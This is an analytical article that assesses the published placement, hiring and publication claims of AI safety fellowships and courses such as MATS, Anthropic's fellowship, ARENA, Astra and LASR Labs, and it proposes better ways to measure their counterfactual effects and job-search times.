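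### The case against relying on graduates' word

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) examined the public claims of 17 programs, including MATS. She is a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of them. None of the programs had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Those that discussed counterfactual effects had only asked participants about them.

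She regards MATS as one of the more open programs but points to an awkward result in the 2024 survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. She argues that people that motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research by themselves. MATS could therefore be crediting its training with outcomes that reflect how well it picks people.

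The general point is sound, but the 30% figure is weak support for it. People may be willing to work unpaid for ten weeks because they expect the program to change their careers, and some could afford it. Their answers show they were keen, but keen people can still fail to get hired, like the respondent who had been applying for years.

Thomas-Walters also asks who would have been hired if the graduate had not. If the employer would have hired someone equally good, the program has helped its graduate without adding a researcher to the field. This question matters far more to donors than to the graduate, and alumni surveys cannot answer it because only the employer knows who came second. She suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of the hire, what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. A commenter added that programs also save employers some of the work of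 finding and assessing candidates, which is a benefit even when another good candidate was available.

In the discussion that followed, Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason anyone gets hired. He argued that the best applicants would presumably take a better option if they had one, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at a leading safety organization. He said that an updated impact analysis was under way and that Coefficient Giving had done detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS.

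Acceleration is a reasonable aim, and it changes what counts as success. If someone would have had the same career anyway but MATS helps them start it a year earlier, that year has value, especially to people who expect very powerful AI soon. But saying that MATS sped up a career is still a claim about what would have happened without the program. Thomas-Walters replied that this claim might even be easier to test, because anyone can observe when a person starts a first job.

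Kidd's argument about better options is less persuasive. It shows that most fellows had no better offer when they accepted, which is weak evidence of where they would have been two years later. In another comment, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options. He thinks the realistic alternative to a program like MATS is for junior researchers to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. If he is right, applicants who narrowly missed a place should be doing clearly worse than those who got one. MATS could check this because it knows who those applicants are.

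### Comparing fellows with the waitlist

One commenter proposed admitting some of the strongest applicants by lottery, which would give the clearest answer. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that a slightly weaker cohort could be a serious loss when time is short, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to Thomas-Walters's earlier proposal to look up what happened to people MATS had already accepted or turned down.

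She prefers a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. She reasons that the last point or two of a score is mostly luck. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any later difference between them comes from the program. As evidence that such scores are imprecise, she cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

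Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff works badly for MATS. The clearest cutoff in the Summer 2026 process was the composite score that decided who reached the mentors, but MATS found that mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring deciles of those who passed it. Nearly all applicants close to the cutoff, on either side, therefore ended up without a place, so comparing them would reveal almost nothing about the program's effect. Mentors' choices decided the final stage, but each stream had its own ranking and there was no common score.

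It would be simpler to compare applicants who received offers with those on the waitlist. In Summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people they wanted to work with, and MATS made offers to 126 and put 63 on the waitlist. MATS would choose the outcome in advance, such as holding a salaried safety research job 18 months after the decision. A researcher who did not know who had received an offer would then check the public profiles of all 189. Nobody would have to fill in a survey, but Thomas-Walters notes that using old application data this way requires either fresh consent or a documented legal basis.

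Suppose 75% of applicants with offers and 60% of those on the waitlist had paid alignment research jobs. MATS could truthfully advertise a 75% placement rate, but the offer would have raised an applicant's chance of having such a job by only 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 1 to 29 points, so the true effect could be negligible or large. Three cohorts of the same size would narrow the interval to about 7 to 23 points. A useful study would have to combine several cohorts or several programs.

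The two groups would not be perfectly matched. Mentors ranked the waitlisted people lower, often after interviews and work tests, and presumably had some reason, so the comparison would make MATS look more effective than it is. Some waitlisted people would also join another program, and some would get into MATS on their next attempt, which MATS says happens routinely. This would shrink the difference between the groups, but the comparison would still be useful to applicants, because they have the same options if they miss out on MATS and want to know how much worse off they will be.

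Another objection is that a program's value may come from a few exceptional people. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, said its program exists mostly for the best three participants in each group, and that no one on a waitlist would be comparable to them. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to have found a safety role without the program. None of them cited data. The comparison would still be right for most newcomers, who are more likely to be near the margin than among the top three.

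The choice of follow-up date could distort the result more than any of this. Eighteen months after the decision, a Summer 2026 fellow who took a twelve-month extension would have only just finished it, while someone on the waitlist could have been in a job for a year. Fellows might look slower at that point and then overtake the others. Checking both groups every six months for three years would avoid the problem and directly test Kidd's claim about acceleration.

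## How many fellows do AI companies hire from their own programs?

More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company, according to Anthropic's announcement for its January 2027 cohort. This figure is much narrower than MATS's 75% because it counts only salaried jobs at one employer. It is also based on better records, since Anthropic knows whom it employs, while MATS has to find out where its alumni went. No other frontier AI company appears to publish a hiring rate for a safety fellowship.

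### From a pilot to a regular program

Anthropic launched its fellowship in December 2024 with places for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career professionals who wanted to move into safety research. They started in March 2025 and worked full-time with Anthropic researchers for six months. Anthropic paid them $2,100 a week but did not employ them, and they worked from shared offices rather than the company's own. Several Anthropic employees had started out as outside collaborators, and the fellowship let people without contacts at the company apply for that kind of collaboration.

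The next round began in October 2025 with about 32 places, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025), which relayed a post by the company. It lasted about two months, with extensions of up to four more months. In 2026 Anthropic set the length at four months and planned cohorts for May, July, and late September or October. If the 2025 rounds filled as planned, they had about 45 fellows in total, so more than 150 of the 200-plus fellows to date must have started later.

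The weekly stipend had reached $3,850 by the January 2026 application deadline, and the research budget had grown from about $10,000 to $15,000 per fellow per month. The program had also expanded beyond safety. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) lists separate tracks for AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

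### A four-month trial

Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. The fellowship works as a long job trial, because Anthropic looks for people who would be interested in a full-time job there and tells them that strong performance may show they are a good fit.

Fellows mostly use public tools, so Anthropic learns more about how well they do research than about how they would work with its internal systems. Some of their research is still directly useful to the company. One fellow developed a way to use a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic describes this method as a key part of the protections it uses when deploying models under its ASL-3 safety standard.

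Many people can't join the trial because fellows must be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada during the program and have the right to work there full-time. The pilot covered only the United States and the United Kingdom, though Anthropic would consider other locations case by case. A strong applicant in India or Nigeria without a work permit for one of the three countries can't take part even remotely, but may still be able to work with Anthropic's researchers through MATS.

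Fellows who meet this rule can still have visa problems when they get a job offer. Anthropic says in its announcement of a residency for senior people that most of its full-time research jobs require moving to San Francisco, so a British or Canadian fellow may need a US visa to accept. Anthropic warns that it can't sponsor visas for every role and candidate, so some fellows with offers may start late or never start.

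### Four hiring claims

Anthropic has described its hiring of fellows in four different ways since December 2025. The earliest description comes from a post on X, reported in *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship* (Blockchain.News, 2025), and the others come from Anthropic's ads and announcements.

| Date | Fellows counted | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | First cohort | 40% | Joined Anthropic full-time |
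| Ad with a January 12, 2026 deadline | "Previous cohorts" | Over 40% | Received a full-time offer |
| Ad with an April 26, 2026 deadline | "Previous cohorts" | 25–50% | Received a full-time offer |
| Announcement for January 2027 | "Past cohorts" | Over 35% | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |

An offer rate is normally higher than a joining rate because some people turn offers down. If 40% of fellows receive an offer and one in eight of them declines, 35% join. So the group in which "over 40%" had offers and the group in which "over 35%" joined could have been equally successful. If the first two rows describe the same people, nearly everyone in the first cohort who had an offer seems to have accepted it.

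The 25–50% range probably means the offer rate was about 25% in one cohort and about 50% in another. Anthropic doesn't identify the cohorts, so applicants can't tell whether the rate was rising or falling. The 50% could also come from a very small cohort, such as one where six of twelve fellows got offers. The later joining rate suggests that the average offer rate across all past cohorts was well above 25%, because fellows can't join without an offer.

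The latest claim may understate total hiring. The December 2025 figure included anyone who joined full-time, but the latest one includes only people who joined to work on AI safety. A fellow who took an engineering job making Claude faster to train would count only toward the December figure. The "past cohorts" may also include fellows from the other tracks. If they do, and those fellows mostly take other kinds of jobs, the joining rate on the safety track could be well above 35%.

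### How many people that is

Forty percent of a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows is four to six people, so one more hire would have raised the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Even with 15 fellows and six hires, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 20% to 64%. The drop from 40% to 35% is therefore very weak evidence that fellows' chances of being hired have fallen.

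The number of people behind the 35% is less certain. Thirty-five percent of 200 is 70, but the hiring rate covers only past cohorts, while the 200 also includes fellows who started in July 2026 and won't finish until about November. If the rate covers only the two 2025 rounds, at their planned sizes, it represents about 15 to 17 people. Based on its published figures, Anthropic has probably hired between 15 and a little over 70 fellows for safety work.

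Both ends of that range imply that Anthropic hired a little over a third of fellows from later cohorts. At that rate, a round of 32 fellows would produce about 11 hires, roughly twice as many as the pilot. A round of that size would produce fewer than six hires only if the rate fell below about 19%. Even if only a quarter of 200 fellows joined, Anthropic would have hired 50.

The number of fellows hired is growing, which is good for the field, but a fellow's own chances depend on the share hired. Nearly two-thirds of past fellows did not join Anthropic's safety staff. Larger cohorts make the program easier to get into only if places grow faster than applications.

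The hiring rate also depends on how many people Anthropic needs. A company expanding quickly may hire fellows it would have turned down in a slower year, and a hiring freeze could bring the rate close to zero even for an excellent cohort. The MATS rate depends less on any one company's plans because it counts jobs at many employers.

### Publication rates

Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish the pilot as first or joint first author of a paper. About 80% of the first cohort, which would be 8 to 12 people, published their work as a paper. Anthropic gave a rate of over 80% for previous cohorts in its ad for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. The latest figure is over 65%, apparently of all 200-plus fellows, which would be at least 130 people.

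Much of this drop could be because recent fellows have had little time to publish. If about 38 of 200 fellows had started too recently to have published anything, and 80% of the rest had published, the overall rate would be 65%. More than 150 fellows seem to have started since the October 2025 round, so this is quite plausible. Fellows also now have four months for a project, compared with six in the pilot.

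A change in wording could hide a larger fall. The earlier figures count papers, while the latest counts fellows who have "published work", which may include more than papers. Anthropic's examples include Petri, an open-source tool for auditing AI models. If the new figure includes tools and blog posts that the old ones left out, the share of fellows with papers could be below 65%.

Publication matters most to the fellows Anthropic doesn't hire, because it gives them a finished project to show other employers. Much of the work a company's own staff do stays private.

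### What Anthropic does not publish

Anthropic doesn't report how long fellows wait between finishing the program and starting a job. The first cohort's six-month fellowship should have ended in mid-September 2025, and 40% of the fellows had joined the company by December 11. If those four to six people all finished on schedule, they waited no more than about three months. This estimate doesn't cover how long the other fellows had to look for work.

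The hiring rate also isn't broken down by fellows' previous experience. Despite its loose entry requirements, Anthropic could admit mostly people with doctorates or a background in machine learning. The pilot's selection criteria included strong experience in machine learning, software engineering or AI research. A senior engineer who joins Anthropic after six months as a fellow has changed fields, and her success is weak evidence of the prospects of someone just out of university. The rate would be much more useful to newcomers if Anthropic published it separately for fellows with less than two years of relevant work.

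Anthropic also says it has supported "many more" fellows into safety work at other organizations, but it gives no number. The phrase could mean that more fellows went elsewhere than joined Anthropic, which would put over 70% in full-time safety jobs, or just that many others went elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't name the employers or say whether any of these positions are grants or further fellowships.

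None of these figures shows how many hires Anthropic would have made without the program. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, which would be unusually easy here because the same company runs the fellowship and makes the hires. Before each cohort started, Anthropic could record which admitted fellows it would be willing to hire immediately. If it would have hired most of the eventual recruits anyway, the fellowship mainly delayed their jobs by four months, but it made a real difference if Anthropic would have rejected them on their applications alone.

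### Anthropic's newer fellowships

Anthropic now uses "fellow" for people doing quite different work. It is taking applications for STEM Fellows and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, who will work from January 12 to May 8, 2027, to help Claude reason better about subjects such as physics, law and philosophy. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that more than 20 people took part in a STEM pilot earlier in 2026. Both programs pay $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months on fixed-term contracts, and are aimed at people with doctorates or similar research experience.

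These are well-paid research jobs, but their main purpose is to make Claude more capable in the fellows' own fields. Conceptual Reasoning Fellows also get access to internal evaluation tools, according to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*. Any future hiring rate for "Anthropic fellows" will be hard to interpret unless the company counts these groups separately.

The residency is closer to the safety fellowship, but it is for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers. It lasts six weeks to six months and pays at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. Residents don't need a background in machine learning, and they get time to study it. The residency could draw some of the most experienced applicants away from the fellowship, which might lower the fellowship's hiring rate without changing a junior fellow's chances of being hired.

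### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship can't have placement results yet, because its first fellows started on September 14, 2026, and finish on February 5, 2027. OpenAI has not announced how many fellows it has. It didn't mention jobs after the program when it announced the fellowship, whereas Anthropic raised the possibility from the beginning.

The terms otherwise closely resemble Anthropic's. According to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), fellows receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing. The stipends total about $80,000 over the program. Applicants who advanced had to take technical tests and interview with mentors. Foreign applicants could qualify with a J-1 exchange visa or an F-1 student visa that allowed them to work, and OpenAI would consider other visas individually.

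OpenAI's fellowship covers a wider range of subjects, including ethics, privacy and the misuse of AI, and invited social scientists as well as computer scientists to apply. Some fellows may therefore go on to good jobs outside alignment research. When OpenAI reports results, it will need to count those jobs separately from safety research positions to make its figures comparable with Anthropic's 35%.

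Fellows who hope to stay at OpenAI will need a safety team to join, and it is also unclear how many safety jobs the company will have for them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI publicized the program hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, which had both worked on the risks of very advanced AI. The fellowship must have taken some time to set up, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI created it for publicity.

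Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run its own safety fellowship, but some of its researchers supervise newcomers through MATS. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes a London stream whose mentors include Victoria Krakovna, who studies whether AI models deceive their developers. If the company hires one of these fellows, the job counts toward MATS's placement rate. DeepMind publishes no figure for how often this happens.

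The MATS and Anthropic figures can also overlap. Someone who finishes MATS, becomes an Anthropic fellow and then takes a safety job at Anthropic is a successful placement for both programs, so adding the two programs' placements together would count that person twice.

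## What do the other research and training programs report?

In June 2026, 6 of the 26 people who finished ARENA's course in London had a confirmed full-time position in AI safety. LASR Labs, also in London, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in who enrolls and when each program counts its graduates, rather than in training quality.

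### ARENA's last-day surveys

ARENA runs a five-week course at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that safety groups and several training programs share. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and tests of what language models can do. The last week is for projects and career advice. ARENA doesn't consider the course truly entry-level. About 5–6% of the 571 applicants for summer 2026 got an offer, and 12 of the 26 people who finished had a doctorate or were studying for one.

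ARENA surveys its participants before the course and again on the last day. In 2026 it surveyed everyone who finished, so its figures avoid the non-response that weakens MATS's surveys. The table gives the last-day answers for five courses.

| Course ended | Participants | Already in AI safety at the start | Confirmed full-time safety position | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply |
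|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 33 | Not given | 4 | Not given | 24 |
| May 2025 | 28 | 8 | 8 | Not given | 19 |
| October 2025 | 27 | 1 | 4 | At least 2 | 23 |
| February 2026 | 29 | 3 | None reported | 4 | 24 |
| June 2026 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

Some people appear in more than one column. In October 2025, for instance, one person with an offer was still applying or planning to apply for jobs. The June 2026 figure for people already in AI safety includes independent researchers and people who had just finished another fellowship.

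Altogether, 22 of the 143 participants (15%) had a confirmed position due to start within four months. The share with a salaried research job was probably lower. In May 2025, ARENA included people continuing work they were already doing, and said that the eight were mainly research scientists or doctoral students. None of the five ARENA reports separates jobs from doctoral places or shows how many people were going on to another fellowship.

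At least half of the 22 had their position before the course began. This was true of all six in June 2026 and most of the eight in May 2025, who came largely to prepare for jobs they already had. So at most 11 of the 143 participants (8%) got a full-time position during the five weeks. The true number is probably lower, because few employers hire that fast. ARENA was encouraged that four people from the autumn 2024 course moved into safety roles so quickly, but it didn't say when they got their offers.

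The number of confirmed positions seems to depend heavily on who enrolls. The two courses that each had eight participants already in the field ended with eight and six confirmed positions. The course with one such participant ended with four, and the course with three ended with none. The rise from none in February 2026 to six in June is therefore not evidence that hiring had picked up.

ARENA has a better claim to credit for some of the jobs that people were still pursuing. In October 2025, it reported one part-time safety role and at least two hiring processes that came out of the course. It reported one more hiring process in February 2026 and two more in June. That makes at least five of 82 people in hiring processes, besides the part-timer. ARENA calls the two in June "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had been offered the job yet.

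ARENA may also save participants time. Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9 to 11 weeks, depending on the cohort, so the course saved them 4 to 6 weeks. One participant in June 2026 thought speed was a minor benefit, and that they would not have studied the material at all without the course's structure. If this is true of many participants, the estimates understate how much the course helped them.

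Some people take the course to find out whether they want to do this work, and ARENA counts a "no" as a useful result. Two participants in autumn 2024 left less sure that AI safety was right for them. A commenter objected that five weeks with all expenses paid is an expensive way to learn this when a hackathon could teach them the same thing. Few people seem to leave the field because of the course. Average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose in all five cohorts, and only one of the 26 people in June 2026 had no plans to look for a safety role. That person preferred to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

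The biggest weakness of these surveys is that they end on the last day of the program, so they don't measure how long graduates then wait for a job. Liza Tennant took the spring 2025 course, which ended on May 30. By mid-September she was a researcher at Google DeepMind and had returned to the course as a guest speaker. That was quick, but she had done doctoral research at University College London and had given a guest lecture on reinforcement learning during the course she attended, so her case is weak evidence about how long a newcomer would wait.

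ARENA could find out what happened to the others with little effort. It has only 143 people to look up, and the first of them finished the course two years ago. It could check public profiles and record when each person who had no safety job at the start first got one.

### Astra and LASR Labs

Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety roles. It doesn't give the size of the cohort, the date of the count or the method. In a forum post about applications due in May 2026, Constellation wrote that 80% of the first cohort "landed" full-time safety roles after the program, which could include people who no longer work in such roles.

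An early call for Astra applications from Constellation refers to METR as ARC Evals, a name METR dropped in late 2023, so the first cohort probably started in early 2024 and had about two years to find these jobs before the 2026 post. Constellation was still using the first cohort's result to recruit fellows for September 2026. It also publishes testimonials from three fellows in the spring 2026 cohort, who praise the mentorship and the community but don't mention jobs.

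The 80% also includes people who don't do technical research. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, and the three then founded the AI Futures Project. They work full-time in AI safety, but on forecasting and policy. Constellation doesn't say how many of the first cohort took technical jobs.

Astra offers a more direct route to a job than a course can. Constellation expects many fellows to join the organizations that supply the mentors. Aryan Bhatt, for example, worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, later joined Redwood, and now runs a team there and mentors Astra fellows. A fellow's prospects may therefore depend on whether the mentor's organization is hiring, much as an Anthropic fellow's do.

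LASR Labs has used its 90% figure in at least three calls for applications. The earliest lists the grantmaker Open Philanthropy among alumni's employers, while the call for summer 2026 uses the grantmaker's new name, Coefficient Giving. LASR Labs repeated the figure for the cohort starting in January 2027. Either the rate has barely changed as new cohorts have graduated, or LASR Labs hasn't updated the figure.

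LASR Labs's wording also makes it unclear who the 90% includes. In its earliest call, LASR Labs said after giving the figure that "many more" alumni had continued working with their supervisors. At most 10% of alumni remained, so "many more" can't be right unless the groups overlap. In later calls, it said that "many" had stayed with their supervisors or were doing AI safety research in a PhD. If the 90% includes these people, it counts doctoral students and possibly people with no salary.

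LASR Labs' latest list of alumni employers includes the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, all of which hire technical researchers. It also includes Coefficient Giving and the EU office that deals with the AI Act, where an alum could well be making grants or working on regulation.

LASR Labs says its program suits people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year, which describes applicants' goals rather than how long graduates take to find work. Fellows finish with a team paper they can show employers. Three LASR papers were accepted to the main NeurIPS conference, one of the field's leading venues, in 2025. At three or four fellows per paper, that would be about 9 to 12 people.

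### Lists, testimonials and an outside assessment

The remaining evidence from individual programs is thinner.

| Program | Date | Graduates covered | Response rate | What the program reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 2026 | First cohort, size not given | Not given | Over 80% now "working full-time in AI safety roles" |
| LASR Labs | Call for January 2027 | "Previous cohorts", number not given | Not given | 90% "have gone on to work in AI safety/security" |
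| Pivotal | Call for summer 2026 | 129 alumni of seven cohorts | Not given | Names of employers, universities and new organizations |
| ERA | Accounts from 2022 to 2025 | 12 of more than 200 fellows | Not applicable | Testimonials |

A few Pivotal Research alumni have founded organizations. Pivotal also lists alumni at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research nonprofit, as well as in Anthropic's fellowship and PhDs at Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere, which are further training rather than jobs. A single alum is enough to put an employer on such a list. Pivotal's own fellowship also covers governance, policy and biosecurity, according to its *Applications Open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* (2025), so some of these routes may not be open to technical fellows.

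Pivotal's fellows rate the program's quality at 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal warns that such scores would be easy to game and don't measure research impact. The same caution applies to ARENA. Its participants gave their highest ratings in February 2026, at 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment, when none of them reported a confirmed job.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents accounts from twelve fellows, about 6% of the more than 200 people ERA has supported. One fellow credits ERA with a big counterfactual impact. ERA chose which accounts to publish, as MATS and Astra did with their testimonials.

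AI Safety Camp instead commissioned an outside assessment from Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy. They disclosed that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, were alumni of the camp and had friends in the community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication. Holton and Yagudin began by asking how the camp might make the whole field more productive, which interests donors more than applicants.

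### What LinkedIn shows

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports a figure similar to Astra's, based on an analyst's reading of over 600 LinkedIn profiles rather than the programs' own counts. The profiles belonged to people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence and aimed at people with PhDs). Around 80% were still working in AI safety, though over 10% had done another fellowship after their first.

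*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers only alumni who had listed their fellowship, and estimates that they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. That would put the total at roughly 1,200 to 1,800 people. If none of the missing alumni worked in AI safety, the true share of alumni working in the field would be 27–40%. If they were half as likely to do so as the people in the dataset, it would be 53–60%.

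As with MATS's surveys, the missing alumni have probably done worse, since people who have left the field have less reason to list a fellowship in it. The dataset also includes people who were still in a fellowship. If the 80% figure includes them as working in AI safety, it partly measures how many people were in training at the time.

The nine programs also differ in their aims. Talos Network and Tarbell, which prepare people for policy and journalism, put more emphasis on job placement, while most of the others focus on research. A journalist who covers AI risk could count toward the 80% without having applied for a research job. The analyst called the results "directional" and was looking for collaborators to study the fellowships' causal effects.

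The 80% rates from Astra, LinkedIn and MATS's earlier announcements for fellows staying in the field are only partly independent, because the LinkedIn dataset includes MATS alumni. MATS probably used public profiles for its own count as well, in which case both counts would tend to miss the same people. Still, the figures make it plausible that most of the alumni who are easy to find have stayed in AI safety in some capacity.

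### Why the rates don't rank the programs

Skills courses such as ARENA take people at an earlier stage than most full-time fellowships. ARENA invited a speaker from MATS to give career advice in June 2026, presumably because many participants would apply to a research fellowship next. At a later stage, Constellation looks for some mid-career people who already know the field for Astra's strategy stream, and gives ERA and Pivotal as examples of where they might have learned about it.

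Suppose someone takes ARENA's course, spends 13 weeks at LASR Labs and then joins the UK AI Security Institute. ARENA's last-day survey would record her as applying for jobs, while LASR Labs would count her in its 90%. ARENA may have contributed just as much to her career, and she might not have got into LASR Labs without it.

Some participants already have safety jobs when they start a program. Eight of the 26 people on ARENA's summer 2026 course came from safety work or another fellowship. If both counted as placements, ARENA would have had a 31% placement rate before the course began. Existing jobs could inflate SPAR's rate even more, because its projects are part-time and participants can keep a safety job they already have. A fair comparison would exclude everyone who had a safety job on the first day, but neither Constellation nor LASR Labs reports how many of its fellows did.

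A program's reported success rate can depend as much on how it defines success as on whom it admits. If a third of the alumni counted in LASR Labs' 90% were doctoral students, policy staff or grantmakers, only 60% of all its alumni would have gone into salaried research. That would still be a very good result, and it might be better than Astra's, since nobody outside Constellation knows how many of the alumni counted in Astra's 80% do research.

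The programs also measure employment at times too far apart to compare. ARENA asks people about their jobs after five weeks, while Astra's first cohort had about two years. Astra would count a fellow who spent eighteen months on short grants before finding a salaried job as a success, just like Michael Chen, who joined METR immediately. A high rate after two years could therefore still include long and uncertain waits for a first paid position.

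## How long after a program does the first paid job come?

None of these programs seems to publish how many months its graduates take to start a first salaried job. The closest data is from a December 2024 follow-up of 18 MATS fellows, almost nine months after their main program ended. Between one and four of them had a salaried safety research job by then. Most of the others were doing independent research or a PhD, and three had no paid position.

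After its Summer 2023 program, MATS wrote that it was too early to judge any career benefits and promised a post on outcomes 6 to 12 months after the program. But its 2024 alumni survey covered people who had finished the program at very different times, and MATS's write-up of the results doesn't include their job start dates.

Start dates are known only for individuals and small groups. Michael Chen joined METR straight after Astra, and four to six of Anthropic's first fellows joined the company within about three months. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey took longer, and was about to join Anthropic in June on a team that deliberately trains flawed models to study them. The survey covered programs up to Summer 2023, so the job must have started at least nine months or so after the main program. But the respondent was in the middle of a PhD and may not have been looking for a job for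 most of that time.

These examples all come from people who found jobs. They leave out people who are still searching, so they make the wait look shorter than it is.

### What a proper measure needs

Universities usually check on graduates at a fixed time after graduation. According to MIT Sloan's *Announcing the 2025-2026 MBA Employment Report*, 91.0% of job seekers in the class of 2025 had an offer within three months. Ethier (2025), in *Job Offers, Accepts Rebounded For MIT Sloan MBAs In 2025*, adds that 87.1% had accepted one and that the previous class's offer rate was 85.1%. The school measured both classes at three months and counted only job seekers, so readers can see that hiring improved.

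Six months is another common checkpoint. The *Destinations Report* from Manning CICS, the computing college at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, follows national guidelines under which colleges finalize outcomes six months after graduation. It separates undergraduates who were working (41%) from those who were continuing their education (32%). Several AI safety programs may be combining these two groups.

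A single checkpoint still doesn't show how long a typical graduate waits. To find that out, a program has to measure the wait from the same event for everyone, check on graduates regularly, and include those without jobs in the calculation. Suppose a program follows 20 graduates who all want a job and checks on them every six months.

| Months after the program | Graduates looking for a job and in contact | Started a job in this period | Estimated share with a job by the end |
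|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 6–12 | 10 | 2 | 44% |
| 12–18 | 8 | 2 | 58% |

After six months, 14 of the 20 graduates (70%) have no job. Four of the 14 then stop answering messages, so the program can follow only ten people through the next period. Eight of those ten (80%) still have no job after a year, so the estimated share without a job is 70% × 80%, or 56%. In the third period, six of the remaining eight (75%) still have no job, and the estimate falls to 56% × 75%, or 42%. This calculation, called the Kaplan–Meier method, includes each person for as long as the program can follow them.

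More than half of the program's graduates were still without a job after a year, and the median wait was between 12 and 18 months. Counting only the ten who found jobs would make the wait look shorter, because most of them took less than six months.

The method assumes that the four graduates who lost touch found jobs at the same rate as those who stayed in touch. If none of the four found a job, 50% of the graduates had one after 18 months, not 58%. A program could reduce this problem by checking the four graduates' public profiles.

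Programs would do better to report the share of graduates who have started a PhD by each date next to the share who have started a job. Treating a new PhD student like someone who has lost touch means assuming she would have found a job about as quickly as the others, while counting her as still looking makes her job search appear to last five years.

Fellows on a funded extension pose a similar problem, but for a shorter time. The simplest solution is to publish two waits, one from the end of the main program and one from the end of the last funded period, as in the example of Ines, the hypothetical MATS fellow.

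### One MATS cohort in 2024

MATS has published enough about its Winter 2023–24 cohort to follow the fellows for most of a year. The 63 fellows did their main research from January 8 to March 15, 2024. Mentors assessed 56 of them, choosing the outcomes they thought each fellow could probably achieve within a year "if they wanted to". The table compares the mentors' answers, from MATS's retrospective on the program, with what MATS later found among fellows who did the extension.

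| Outcome | Fellows whose mentors thought they could achieve it | Result among extension fellows |
|---|---|---|
| First-author paper at a top conference | 43 of 56 (77%) | 43% or 57% had a paper accepted, of any kind |
| Job offer from an AI lab's safety team | 23 of 56 (41%) | No clear case among those who planned it |
| Founding an AI safety research organization | 9 of 56 (16%) | 1 of 18 |

The first row has two results because MATS gives two figures for the share of fellows with peer-reviewed work. It says in its summary that 75% of fellows published something and that conferences accepted work from 57% of those, which comes to 43% of all fellows. Later, it says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

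The 41% reflects mentors' judgments of ability, so it isn't a forecast of how many fellows would be hired. A mentor who meets a fellow every week learns a lot about her research, less about how she will do in a company's interviews, and nothing about how many vacancies there will be. At the end of the main program, one fellow, who had never set aside three months to practice for coding interviews, described them as a major blocker. Another worried about "getting past the resume screen".

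The two groups in the table also differ. Fellows who went straight into a job had less reason to do the extension, so the follow-up could have missed some of the quickest hires. MATS noted that fewer mentors had hired their fellows immediately after this program than after the previous one, but it didn't give numbers. Vanessa Kosoy, a mentor who works on alignment theory, said she had got a researcher from the previous cohort hired to work on her research agenda.

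Even so, 41% of 18 people would be about seven, and MATS found no clear case, although it says most of the extension fellows were aiming for a frontier company. A few offers could have arrived in the remaining three months of the mentors' year. Still, a mentor's opinion that someone is good enough for a company's safety team looks like a poor guide to whether she will soon work there.

Of the 63 fellows, 50 applied for the extension and 36 got in. Most had to find their own funding, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work on AI risk. The Long-Term Future Fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it. The extension ran from April 1 to July 25, and 16 fellows completed a survey toward the end. Their median certainty about their career plans was 6.5 out of 10. Most worried about how few safety jobs there were and whether they had enough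 experience for technical roles. One example given was that top companies ask for "3-5 years" of engineering experience.

In early December, MATS had information on 18 of the 36 extension fellows from interviews and a second survey.

| Situation in December 2024 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Job at a technical safety organization | 6% | 1 |
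| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 6% | 1 |
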